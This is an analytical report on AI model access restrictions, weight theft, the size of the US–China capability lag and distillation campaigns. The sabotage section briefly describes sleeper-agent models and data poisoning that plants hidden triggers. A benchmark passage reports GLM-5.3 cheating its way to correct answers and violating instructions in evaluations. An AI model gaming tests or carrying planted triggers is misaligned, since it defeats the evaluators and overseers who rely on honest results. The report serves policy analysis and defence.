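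Restriction can both help and hinder defenders. Project Glasswing's members had Mythos Preview for nine weeks before the public could buy anything similar, but the many organisations outside the programme did not have it. Chris Wysopal, co-founder of the security firm Veracode, told WIRED that the question was whether a given restriction reduced the risk or "mainly slows down the people trying to make systems safer". Nobody has made that comparison for Glasswing, and making it would require knowing how many flaws attackers would have found in those nine weeks.

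### What the public does not learn

When developers hold back their best models, outsiders know less about what AI can do. The government and the companies kept the encryption findings secret for months. VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He compares this to a secret regulatory regime, though he approves of how officials and companies handled the encryption findings.

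Telling the public only part of the story caused confusion. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of seemingly mixed warnings from government and industry that left even security experts unsure how serious the threat was. Cryptocurrency prices plunged, and the companies and the White House then coordinated their statements to calm the public.

Hurel accepts that there are good reasons for giving different users different levels of access, but asks who sets the levels, by what published criteria, and how anyone can appeal. Under a June executive order, developers can voluntarily show the US government some models before release, but the threshold for choosing those models is classified. The White House isn't publishing its framework for evaluating frontier models either, according to the Center for AI Safety. The European Union's AI Office can also request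 access to models, but under a published law. Hurel fears that without a shared standard, each developer will have to bargain alone with a government that can punish it, and will let that government shape its products.

Protecting a lead doesn't require this much secrecy. Toner separates trade secrets, such as model weights, training recipes and full datasets, from five kinds of information that developers should share:

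- results of tests of a model's capabilities and risks
- the goals or specifications that the developer trains the model to follow
- the developer's reasons for thinking that its precautions are sufficient
- data on how it uses AI internally and how far AI is automating its research
- employees' warnings about risks to public safety

Some of this can be shared privately. Toner suggests giving the government results that bear on national security, such as tests of hacking ability, and letting independent auditors check other sensitive material inside the company under a confidentiality agreement. Sharing also adds less risk than it seems to, because the information is already on the company's own computers, where spies may reach it.

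Toner's two categories overlap slightly. The evidence Anthropic redacted from METR's report on the company's research speed-up belongs to the fourth kind on Toner's list. An auditor such as METR can see such evidence and publish only its conclusions, but the public then has to trust the auditor's judgement.

### Short and selective restrictions

Supporters can reply that most of these drawbacks depend on how long a restriction lasts and how much it covers. The public waited only nine weeks for a Mythos-class model. In late June, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request, and had released the model by late July. A delay of a few weeks will lead few customers to change supplier and few governments to build their own model.

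A few months may also be worth a lot at the right moment. In August, companies including OpenAI and Anthropic published an open letter about a "defenders' window" (Insurance Journal, *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve*, 2026). They predicted more frequent and complex AI attacks in the coming months, and urged people to use AI now to fix weaknesses that had built up over years. A few months could matter as much in research if AI speeds it up as much as Aschenbrenner expected.

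However, a short restriction can't delay a distiller for long, because nine weeks without a model's answers sets it back by about nine weeks at most. A developer would also have to recognise the critical moment, or else restrict access every time it had a better model, which is what customers fear. OpenAI went along with the GPT-5.6 request, but said it did not want "this kind of government access process" to become the long-term default. A business deciding which model to build on will care more that the June suspension came without warning than that it was short. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and had to switch both models off immediately.

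## The case that a lead is only as safe as the developer's own security

Limits on customers cannot protect a lead if a rival steals the model. The research organisation RAND (2024) described this danger in a study of how to secure model weights, for which it interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at frontier AI companies. Aschenbrenner wrote more bluntly the same year, in *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that American developers were handing their key secrets to the Chinese Communist Party "on a silver platter".

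Brianna Rosen, who worked at the White House National Security Council, says that OpenAI and Anthropic are well short of the security they need against a state as capable as China. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks AI companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more" (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also called on governments to require developers to secure their systems.

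These officials do not oppose restricting access. Rosen and Covino wrote in *After Mythos* that programmes like Project Glasswing give defenders an advantage, provided agencies share information quickly enough for people to fix the flaws. But if the officials are right about security, restricting customers' access does much less to preserve a lead than it seems to.

### A model that rivals cannot buy

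Anyone can pay to use a model that is on sale and find out what it can do. Lohn (2026), who leads a Georgetown University team that studies AI and cybersecurity, told a US government commission in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* that nobody in China could try Mythos Preview, so China would have to steal the model to learn what it could do. According to The Next Web's summary of a Bloomberg report, Chinese officials feared that others would use Mythos against their country and resented having no access to it even for ordinary purposes.

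A thief may also want what a model has already found. Lohn notes that AI companies have a backlog of thousands of newly discovered software flaws. The methods behind December's encryption findings would be another obvious target.

Lohn also gives reasons to think China's motives are mixed. Chinese developers compete mainly by offering free models that are good enough for many uses, and their government blocks American AI services. The government may fear relying on technology that a foreign supplier could cut off or tamper with. A stolen model carries some of the same risk, because its maker might have hidden something harmful in it.

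Selling the model wouldn't remove the temptation to steal it, since customers still have to accept the developer's prices, safeguards and monitoring. Withholding a model probably makes theft more likely, but there is no good estimate of how much.

### What a thief gets

RAND describes the weights as an AI company's "crown jewels", and cites estimates that training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To use stolen weights, a thief needs only the model's architecture, which is the structure the weights fit into, and enough chips to run the model. The architecture is easier to steal than the weights, and a thief may be able to work it out from them. RAND estimated that running the model would cost less than half a cent for about 750 words.

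The thief also escapes the developer's safeguards. Ladish (2024), in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, described how researchers at Palisade Research, the non-profit that Ladish runs, removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars. With some internal models, a thief would not need to do this. *Closing the AI Security Gap* points out that developers keep versions without safeguards to use in testing, and train others to misbehave so that researchers can study them. It therefore recommends that companies protect their riskiest internal models more strongly than the models they sell.

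A rival developer that steals a model's weights can also use them to generate training data, and the original developer can't cut off its access. The Cipher Brief warns of a "take and transfer" approach, in which Chinese developers steal a large model and distill it into smaller ones that are cheaper to run. None of the original developer's measures against distillation through its API would then protect that model.

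### Which rivals the rules keep out

Security reviews reportedly found that OpenAI and Anthropic can keep out criminals but not skilled hackers working for a state, though Anthropic disputes that description of the reviews (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). If the description is accurate, a withheld model may be out of reach for a German bank or a start-up in Shanghai, but not for Chinese intelligence. The restriction then helps the leader's strongest rival relative to everyone else, including the leader's allies. The Cipher Brief warns that if developers don't tell US officials about their internal models, Chinese hackers may end up knowing more about those models than American security leaders do.

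This argument is a serious objection to restricting access to stay ahead of China, but a much weaker one to restricting access to prevent misuse. Most criminals can't break into a well-defended company, so refusing them accounts still helps.

A spy agency may also keep a stolen model to itself, because giving it to Chinese AI companies would let more people know about the theft and make the victim more likely to find out. If the agency used the model only for its own hacking, it would gain a dangerous tool but would not help those companies build their next models sooner.

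### How much access rules add at different levels of security

Access rules extend a lead less when security is weak, as in the earlier example with a 30% chance of theft. To see how much the effect varies, suppose, as an illustration, that a rival needs eight months to match the leader unaided, but only one month if it steals the model. If the probability of theft is q, the expected lead, meaning the average over many such cases, is:

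(1 − q) × 8 + q × 1 months

Now suppose access rules slow the rival's own work by three months, so it needs 11 months unaided instead of eight. The rules make no difference if the rival steals the model, so if the probability of theft is q, they add 3 × (1 − q) months to the expected lead. That is 2.7 months when q is 10%, but only 1.5 when it is 50%. Eight months is close to the actual gap between Chinese and American AI, which Rosen and Covino put at seven to eight months. The other numbers are invented.

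| Probability of theft | Expected lead without access rules (months) | Expected lead with access rules (months) | Months that the rules add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.0 | 11.0 | 3.0 |
| 10% | 7.3 | 10.0 | 2.7 |
| 50% | 4.5 | 6.0 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 1.7 | 2.0 | 0.3 |

Security is also worth more to a developer that restricts access, because a developer with a longer lead has more to lose from a theft. Cutting the probability of theft from 50% to 10% adds 2.8 months to the lead without access rules and four months with them.

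The same formula helps assess the worry that withholding a model invites theft. If the probability of theft starts at 10%, withholding the model would have to raise it above 37%, a very large increase, to make the expected lead shorter than it would be without the rules. A smaller increase, to 25%, would still cut the time the rules add to the expected lead from 2.7 months to 1.2.

Averages can mislead anyone planning around a lead. With a 50% probability of theft and no access rules, the average lead is 4.5 months, but the actual lead is either eight months or one. If a government needs six months to have dangerous software flaws repaired, it has an even chance of running out of time. Access rules that extend the eight months to 11 do not change those odds, but better security does, because it makes theft less likely.

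Security measures can also slow the leader down. Rosen wants companies to isolate their systems from outside networks and limit what employees can see, and Mehta notes that this could delay new models. In the example without access rules, a developer that cut the probability of theft from 50% to 10% would still benefit overall unless the measures delayed its research by more than about three months.

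Some people doubt that any such measures would work. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage half-jokingly calls someone a "security doomer" if they think that developers can't stop sophisticated state attackers, or that stopping them would slow research too much to be worthwhile. Brundage agrees that the task is very hard, partly because an attacker has to succeed only once, but thinks it makes sense to focus on protecting model weights. If the doomers are right, theft will remain likely however much developers spend, and restricting customers' access will do little to preserve a lead over a determined state.

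### Why a theft might not close the gap for long

A stolen model soon becomes outdated. Suppose the leader keeps improving its models, and the rival in the example can run the stolen one but learns nothing from it. The rival is one month behind when it gets the model working, and it falls another month behind with each month that passes. After seven months of this, it is eight months behind again, because its own researchers have only just caught up with the model it stole.

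But the rival could steal again. If it got a new model working every three months, it would never be more than four months behind. Ladish says victims never detect most attacks by states, so a thief who gets in once may be able to return.

Running a stolen model also takes more than the file. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, argues that modern models depend on complex tools and infrastructure. 4o4 AI's summary of the same title gives Lambert's rough estimate that a model with eight trillion weights would need about 100 Nvidia H100 chips, costing around $10,000 a day. That is less than $4 million a year, which would deter many criminals but is trivial for a large state.

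Computing power limits a state more when it wants to run many copies of a model. A country short of chips would struggle to match Anthropic's 30,000 or so research and engineering agents, even with the same model. It could still use the model for hacking or for the research problems where it would help most.

A thief doesn't get the team that built the model, either. Lohn compares this with the machines that print the finest patterns on computer chips. Someone with stolen designs would still struggle to build one, and keeping it running takes decades of experience, most of it in engineers' heads. But Lohn thinks this protection is weakening, because companies are writing down more of what they know so that AI agents can use it, and hackers can copy whatever is written down. Lambert's example of the tools around a model is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, but the company accidentally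 exposed its source code in March.

A rival that also steals research methods can use them to train new models, so it isn't limited to running an ageing one. A separate RAND study found that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that pace, a rival whose methods are a year out of date needs about 2.8 times (2^(12/8)) as much computing power to get the same result. Stealing the newer methods would help it as much as nearly tripling its supply of chips. Methods are also harder to protect than weights, because a developer can't keep them all on secured servers.

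The stolen model can also help the thief with research, as it helps the leader's staff. Ladish worries that whoever was willing to steal a model would "race ahead and scale the model even more", with less caution than its makers. A rival with skilled researchers and plenty of chips could therefore turn one theft into a lasting gain, but without them the benefit would fade within months unless the rival kept stealing.

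### Sabotage

An intruder who can copy a model may also be able to damage it, and Rosen and Covino want developers to guard against sabotage as well as theft. Researchers have trained "sleeper agent" models that seem harmless in tests and misbehave later. The Cipher Brief says China could use similar techniques to sabotage AI systems intended for American infrastructure or defence.

An attacker may be able to tamper with a model without entering the developer's network, because developers collect much of their training text from the public web. Lohn cites research showing that as few as 250 planted documents can put a hidden trigger into a model.

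Sabotage shortens a lead by setting the leader back. If an attacker ruins a training run and the developer loses three months, an eight-month lead falls to five, even though the rival has learned nothing. A developer that only finds signs of an intruder may also lose time, because it has to check whether it can still trust its models. The damage could also spread if the developer uses a corrupted model to write code or training data for the next one.

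Limits on customers do nothing to prevent sabotage. If Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are right about when states would resort to it, limits that lengthen the lead may even encourage it. A state has more reason to sabotage the leader if it can't buy the leader's model, steal it or build its own.

Defences against theft do not always stop sabotage, which RAND's 2024 study left outside its scope. For example, a cap on how much data can leave the network would slow a thief trying to remove several terabytes of weights, but it would not stop an intruder from changing a few files inside.

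## How large the lead is and how fast others catch up

Most estimates made in 2026 put the best Chinese or open-weight models between four and ten months behind the best models that American companies sell. Much of that spread comes from differences in how analysts convert scores into months. Chinese companies currently make the leading open-weight models, so comparing open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private, gives much the same result as comparing China with the United States.

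### From a score to a number of months

Epoch AI measures general ability with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts many benchmarks on one scale. The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains the method. Epoch estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, and adjusts them until they predict the actual scores as closely as possible. In its usual form, the prediction is:

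expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

Here C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch can therefore compare two models that have never been run on the same benchmark.

Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came out on April 20, 2026 and scores 151.6 on the index. OpenAI's GPT-5, a closed model, came out on August 7, 2025 and scores 150.0. Since Kimi K2.6 scores slightly higher, it was at most 8.4 months behind, the time between the two releases. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the next closed model in the comparison, came out on November 18, 2025 and scores 153.5. Counting from that date gives a lag of only 5.1 months. A straight line between the two closed models reaches 151.6 in late September, which gives a lag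 of about 6.8 months.

The scores are uncertain too. Epoch's interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, and the top of that range is roughly what OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored when it came out three days later. Epoch therefore randomly resamples its benchmark results many times and recalculates the index each time. It counts an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of these reruns, a lenient threshold that favors the open model.

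### Epoch's estimates and two others

Using this method, Epoch AI found in October 2025 that open-weight models had lagged by an average of three months, or about seven index points, since January 2023. In May 2026, it put the average lag since January 2026 at four months, or eight points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11). This is weak evidence that the lead is growing, because the difference is small and the second estimate covers only five months.

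The rule for what counts as catching up makes a bigger difference. Epoch's estimate of the lag would rise from four months to six if it required the open model's best-estimate score to be higher than the closed model's. The lag looks longer still when estimated from the gap in scores. The top score rose by 9.4 points in the 8.5 months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, or about 1.1 points a month, so an eight-point gap represents roughly seven months of progress.

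Epoch has separately estimated that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of about 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. That average includes a period when Meta's Llama models led the open-weight field and Chinese models were further behind.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs its own tests of models' hacking skills. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short tasks as models released four months earlier. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it was nearly seven months behind. Open models from the first nine months of 2025 had been 6 to 10 months behind.

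In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measured the gap with Epoch's hacking version of the ECI. The best open model, GLM-5.3, scored where closed models had been six to seven months earlier. The gap may well have widened since the summer, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had raised the frontier sharply in April, and AISI had warned that its results did not predict whether open models would repeat those jumps. But Epoch and AISI use different tests, so their figures don't prove that it widened.

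The choice of tests can matter even more than the method. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July, scaling01 placed it about 1.5 months behind on an index from the company Artificial Analysis, which gives heavy weight to agents and short coding tasks. On a preliminary ECI score, it was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. It did well at coding but poorly on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, where it trailed the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro.

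### Why private tests show a larger gap

A 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks found that open models were 4 to 6 months behind closed ones on public tests, but 8 to 10 months behind on private tests, whose questions developers cannot see. The lag is the time between the first closed model reaching a given score on a test and the first open model reaching it. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview reached several scores in September 2024 that DeepSeek's R1 matched 4.3 months later.

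The likely explanation is that developers of open models prepare more heavily for the public tests. Some may leave test questions in their training data by accident. Others build practice tasks that closely resemble the test, which raises a model's score more than its general ability. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, also argues that the leading American companies know better which abilities matter in practice. If so, the gap in ordinary work could be even larger than the one on private tests.

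Other biases make the private gap look too large. To keep the questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and small errors in the hosting can lower the scores. OpenAI also had access to some FrontierMath material, which may have helped its models reach a given score sooner. Still, government testing agrees better with a gap of around half a year than with the shortest estimates. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

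A model can also get a high score by breaking the rules. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on tests by the security company Irregular, in which GLM-5.3 succeeded at multi-stage attacks but violated its instructions in separate evaluations.

### Whether the gap is closing

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that followers catch up twice as fast in each new era of AI. They divide the history of language models into eras of early scaling, reasoning and agents, and measure how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each era. Open models took 8.5 months in the reasoning era. In the agent era, Kimi K2.6 passed Anthropic's Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six.

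The trend rests on only two halvings across three eras, and the choice of models and tests was partly subjective. It also measures how quickly followers reach a past level of capability. Leaders keep advancing in the meantime, so a follower can match last year's breakthrough sooner and still be no closer to the current frontier. OpenAI and Anthropic together released a new model every 51 days on average in the agent era, compared with every 120 days in the reasoning era. The analysis of 17 benchmarks, which compared models at many levels of ability, found that the gap was smallest in January 2025 and has grown since.

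Even a constant lag in months can mean a growing difference in what the models can do. AISI measures the length of hacking tasks that models can complete reliably, judged by how long the tasks take a human expert. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI's estimate of the doubling time for this length fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. A leader six months ahead can handle tasks 1.7 times as long as the follower's if the doubling time is eight months, and 2.4 times as long if it is 4.7 months.

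### Models that outsiders cannot test

Published estimates mostly measure how long ago the leader had the ability that the follower has now. A capability lead is the time the follower still needs to reach the leader's current ability. The two are equal if both advance at the same steady pace, but if the leader is speeding up, these estimates understate the lead.

Backward-looking and forward-looking estimates of the lead can differ widely, as Mythos Preview shows. Kimi K3 was much weaker than Mythos Preview, so Mythos Preview didn't affect scaling01's backward-looking estimate for Kimi K3. The forward-looking estimate was much longer. In July, scaling01 extended each company's trend and predicted that Moonshot and Z.ai would reach Mythos Preview's general ability in late December, 8.6 and 8.8 months after its announcement. The trend for all Chinese developers gave 11 months. These predictions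 depend on few data points, and the 90% interval for Z.ai ran from 6.6 to 12.5 months.

Epoch can only include models with enough public scores, so its May estimate left out Mythos Preview. Scaling01 estimated that Mythos Preview would score about 161, or 1.6 points above GPT-5.5 Pro. At 1.1 points a month, leaving it out made the lead look about a month and a half shorter.

Developers also finish models well before they release them. Cloutier and colleagues report that OpenAI completed GPT-4's training 218 days before its release. If Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February, about 114 days passed before the public could use Fable 5. Followers also delay their releases, so only the difference between the delays affects the lead. Scaling01 guesses that more thorough safety testing by American companies adds about a month.

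### When a cheaper model is good enough

A lead of several months may matter little to a user whose task an older model can already do. AISI compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In an older pair, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28.

A follower's model can also be good enough for an attacker. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published for Firefox but not yet shipped to users. The model worked out what each fix repaired and built working attacks on six recent versions of the browser. Each attack cost about $1,000, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. A better American model would not protect users who had not yet received the update.

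The best model keeps more of its value for research and other open-ended work. Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on their combined tests, but they still prefer Fable for their own daily work. Lambert expects leading companies to keep finding valuable tasks that open models can't yet do, and predicts that open models will stay six to nine months behind. A lead can therefore still matter for building the next model after it has lost most of its value for preventing misuse.

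### Computing power and falling costs

The gap in computing power is much wider than the gap in scores. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones do less computing per unit of electricity. This comparison covers only two sites, but the ratio is consistent with how much more Anthropic spends on computing than its Chinese rivals.

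Chinese companies do not appear to be years behind, despite having so little computing power. According to estimates in Epoch's May data, training Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about an eleventh of GPT-5's 6.6 × 10²⁵. Kimi K2.5 was released in January 2026, less than six months after GPT-5, and scored only 1.8 points lower. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that better algorithms halved the computing power needed every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, an elevenfold saving should take about 28 months.

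An error in the GPT-5 figure, which Epoch labels speculative, may explain part of the discrepancy. Algorithms have probably also improved faster since 2023, and Moonshot could learn from other companies' published methods and perhaps from their models' answers. Another reason, Lambert suggests, is that ability rises only with the logarithm of computing power. If each equal step up in ability takes ten times as many operations, a company with ten times the chips gains only one step.

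That advantage also shrinks for any fixed level of ability, because using AI is getting cheaper. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold drop that was far faster than the average.

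If the cost of running a model falls at the average rate, someone with a tenth of the leader's budget could afford the same performance after about 11 months. But lower running costs help a follower only once it has a model to run. The leader's costs fall too, and it can use the savings to run more copies or tackle harder problems.

### How soon others matched Mythos Preview

Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview is the most direct test so far of how long withholding a model keeps others from matching its abilities. The clearest comparison uses two benchmarks that were still hard in 2026. "The Last Ones" is AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. ExploitBench gives a model 41 real flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser, and measures how far it gets towards taking control.

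| Model | Release in 2026 | Days after Mythos Preview | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (restricted) | April 7 | 0 | A later version completes "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts |
| GPT-5.5 (on sale) | April 23 | 16 | Completes it in 3 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | June 16 | 70 | Reaches step 11 on average; 24% on ExploitBench |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (on sale) | July 9 | 93 | 76.5% on ExploitBench |
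| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | July 16 | 100 | Completes "The Last Ones" in 1 of 10; 32% on ExploitBench |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | August 14 | 129 | 54.4% on ExploitBench |

GPT-5.5 matched only part of what Mythos Preview could do. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that some early comparisons used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview, which was about as good as GPT-5.5. The version that Glasswing's members received was much better at building attacks. Epoch estimated that this version was seven months ahead of the previous trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13), compared with about three months for GPT-5.5. The version members received also completed AISI's second simulated network in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before.

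GPT-5.6 Sol is a stronger candidate for the first full match. *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai's description of its model, lists ExploitBench scores of 76.5% for Sol and 78.0% for Fable 5. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* attributes the 78.0% to Mythos 5, the version with fewer limits. Either way, Sol scored close to a successor of Mythos Preview three months after the restricted release.

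Kimi K3 was the first of these open-weight models to complete the simulated network "The Last Ones", but only once. In a joint assessment, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that it reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. By then four closed models on public release had also completed the network, the most reliable in seven of ten attempts. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious kind of attack, while the best models did so on 20 of the 41 flaws.

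GLM-5.3 came closer to the leading models. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of whether a model can trigger known software flaws, compared with 83.8% for Fable 5 and 83.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Epoch thinks CyberGym is now too easy to separate the best models. On ExploitGym, a larger test of building attacks, GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks in six hours, compared with 247 for Fable 5 and 293 for Sol.

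*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic in September, says that models with abilities like Mythos Preview's "have now arrived". GLM-5.3 can build complete attacks by itself, which is the ability that matters most for misuse, but its test scores do not show that it was Mythos Preview's equal. Anthropic also competes with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3.

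The dates show that restricting access did not give Anthropic a long monopoly, but not how many months it added to its lead, because nobody knows when the same rivals would have caught up if Anthropic had sold the model in April. OpenAI must have done most of the work on GPT-5.5 before April 7, so it would probably have released that model at about the same time either way.

Anthropic sold Opus 4.6 openly, so it offers a rough comparison with the restricted Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on AISI's short tasks after 131 days. GLM-5.3 appeared 129 days after Mythos Preview and was still well behind Mythos 5 at building attacks, although Mythos 5 was only modestly better than Mythos Preview. Restriction may not explain the difference, because Mythos Preview was also a much bigger jump. A follower that stayed four to seven months behind the old trend would need another seven months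 to reach a model that far above it. That makes 11 to 14 months in all, even if the follower could buy access to the model from the start.

Access was also restricted for only part of the period. Fable 5 first went on sale in June, and GPT-5.6 Sol followed in July, so Z.ai could have learned from either before it finished GLM-5.3. Z.ai says that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that all its gains came from later training, which included practice on hacking tasks. A company can do that kind of training in a couple of months. Isolating the effect of restriction would require several comparable advances, some sold immediately and some withheld, and so far Mythos Preview is the only withheld one with a record this detailed.

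## Whether a model's abilities can be copied from its answers

Z.ai used other companies' models to help give GLM-5.3 its hacking skills, according to Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026). Z.ai's researchers turned public records of software flaws into practice problems, collected solutions from another American company's best model, and used Anthropic's Opus 4.6 mainly to grade them. Distillation like this can pass on a lot of skill to a follower that has no access to the original model's weights, but it doesn't reproduce the whole model, and analysts disagree about how much time it saves.

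### Learning from the teacher's probabilities

The term "distillation" comes from a method that Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean of Google described in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They wanted a small model that takes less computing power to run (the student) to do nearly as well as a large one (the teacher).

Suppose the teacher is shown a photograph of a dog and assigns a probability of 90% to "dog", 9% to "wolf" and 1% to "car". An ordinary training label would be just "dog". The teacher's percentages also show that dogs look more like wolves than like cars, and the student can learn that too.

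A model first computes a score z for each possible answer, then converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) ÷ Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

T is called the temperature. At T = 1 the formula gives the model's normal probabilities, and a higher T evens them out, so that unlikely answers count for more in training. At T = 2, the teacher's 90%, 9% and 1% become about 70%, 22% and 7%. Training adjusts the student to make the following loss as small as possible:

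loss = α × H(y, q) + (1 − α) × T² × H(p_T, q_T)

H(a, b) = −Σᵢ aᵢ ln bᵢ

Here y is the correct label, q is the student's normal probabilities, and p_T and q_T are the teacher's and the student's probabilities at temperature T. H measures how badly the second set of probabilities fits the first. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the label counts compared with the teacher. A higher temperature weakens the teacher's effect on each adjustment, and the factor T² compensates for this.

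Suppose two students both give "dog" 90%, but one matches the teacher's probabilities for "wolf" and "car" while the other gives them 5% each. Both have the same loss against the label, −ln 0.9 = 0.105. Against the teacher's probabilities at T = 1, the first student's loss is 0.36 and the second's is 0.39, so training on those probabilities, unlike training on the label, pushes the second student to rate "wolf" above "car".

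### Learning from written answers

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and picks one. Nathan Lambert points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the 2015 method does not work through a commercial API, because a customer sees the chosen tokens but not the full set of probabilities.

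What people now call distillation is simpler. The follower collects the teacher's written answers and trains its own model to predict them. For an answer made up of tokens w₁ to wₙ, the loss is:

loss = −Σₜ ln q(wₜ | question, w₁ … wₜ₋₁)

This is the first term of the 2015 formula, summed over the whole answer, with the token the teacher chose in place of the correct label. Each answer carries less information than the full probabilities would, but the follower can ask for millions of answers.

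Followers use the teacher model's answers at several stages of training. Developers first pre-train a model on a huge amount of text. They then refine it with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good solutions, and reinforcement learning, in which it attempts problems itself and training strengthens whatever worked. The teacher can create practice problems and solve them, giving the follower synthetic data. CNAS adds that the teacher can clean the follower's existing data by removing duplicates and subtle reasoning errors. During reinforcement learning, the teacher can grade the student model's attempts.

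The most sought-after output is the teacher's reasoning, which it writes before it answers. Lambert says in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that answers without the reasoning would be very hard to train on. Lambert also thinks some Chinese models introduce themselves as Claude because fine-tuning on a teacher's output taught them to predict text in which that name often appears.

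### The campaigns disclosed in 2026

Anthropic made the first detailed accusation on February 23. It said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to make more than 16 million exchanges (each a request and its answer) with Claude. DeepSeek had asked Claude to reconstruct, step by step, the reasoning behind finished answers, and to write censor-friendly replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

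The numbers in Anthropic's September report are much larger.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Disclosed in February | 150,000 |
| Moonshot | Disclosed in February | 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Disclosed in February | 13 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million |
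| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million |

The September report also names SenseTime, which bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax again.

Such counts can change a lot as an investigation goes on. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* describes an earlier letter to two senators, in which Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges by Alibaba from April to June. Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, so July can account for at most 93 million of the later total. That leaves at least 58 million for May and June, twice the letter's count for a longer period. Anthropic must have found more traffic after writing the letter, or started counting more broadly.

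Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek also secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude. The customers thought they were using a Chinese model but got Claude's answers, some of which the companies kept for training. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. This gave it realistic questions as well as answers, and Lambert says finding the questions is now often the hardest part of building a fine-tuning set.

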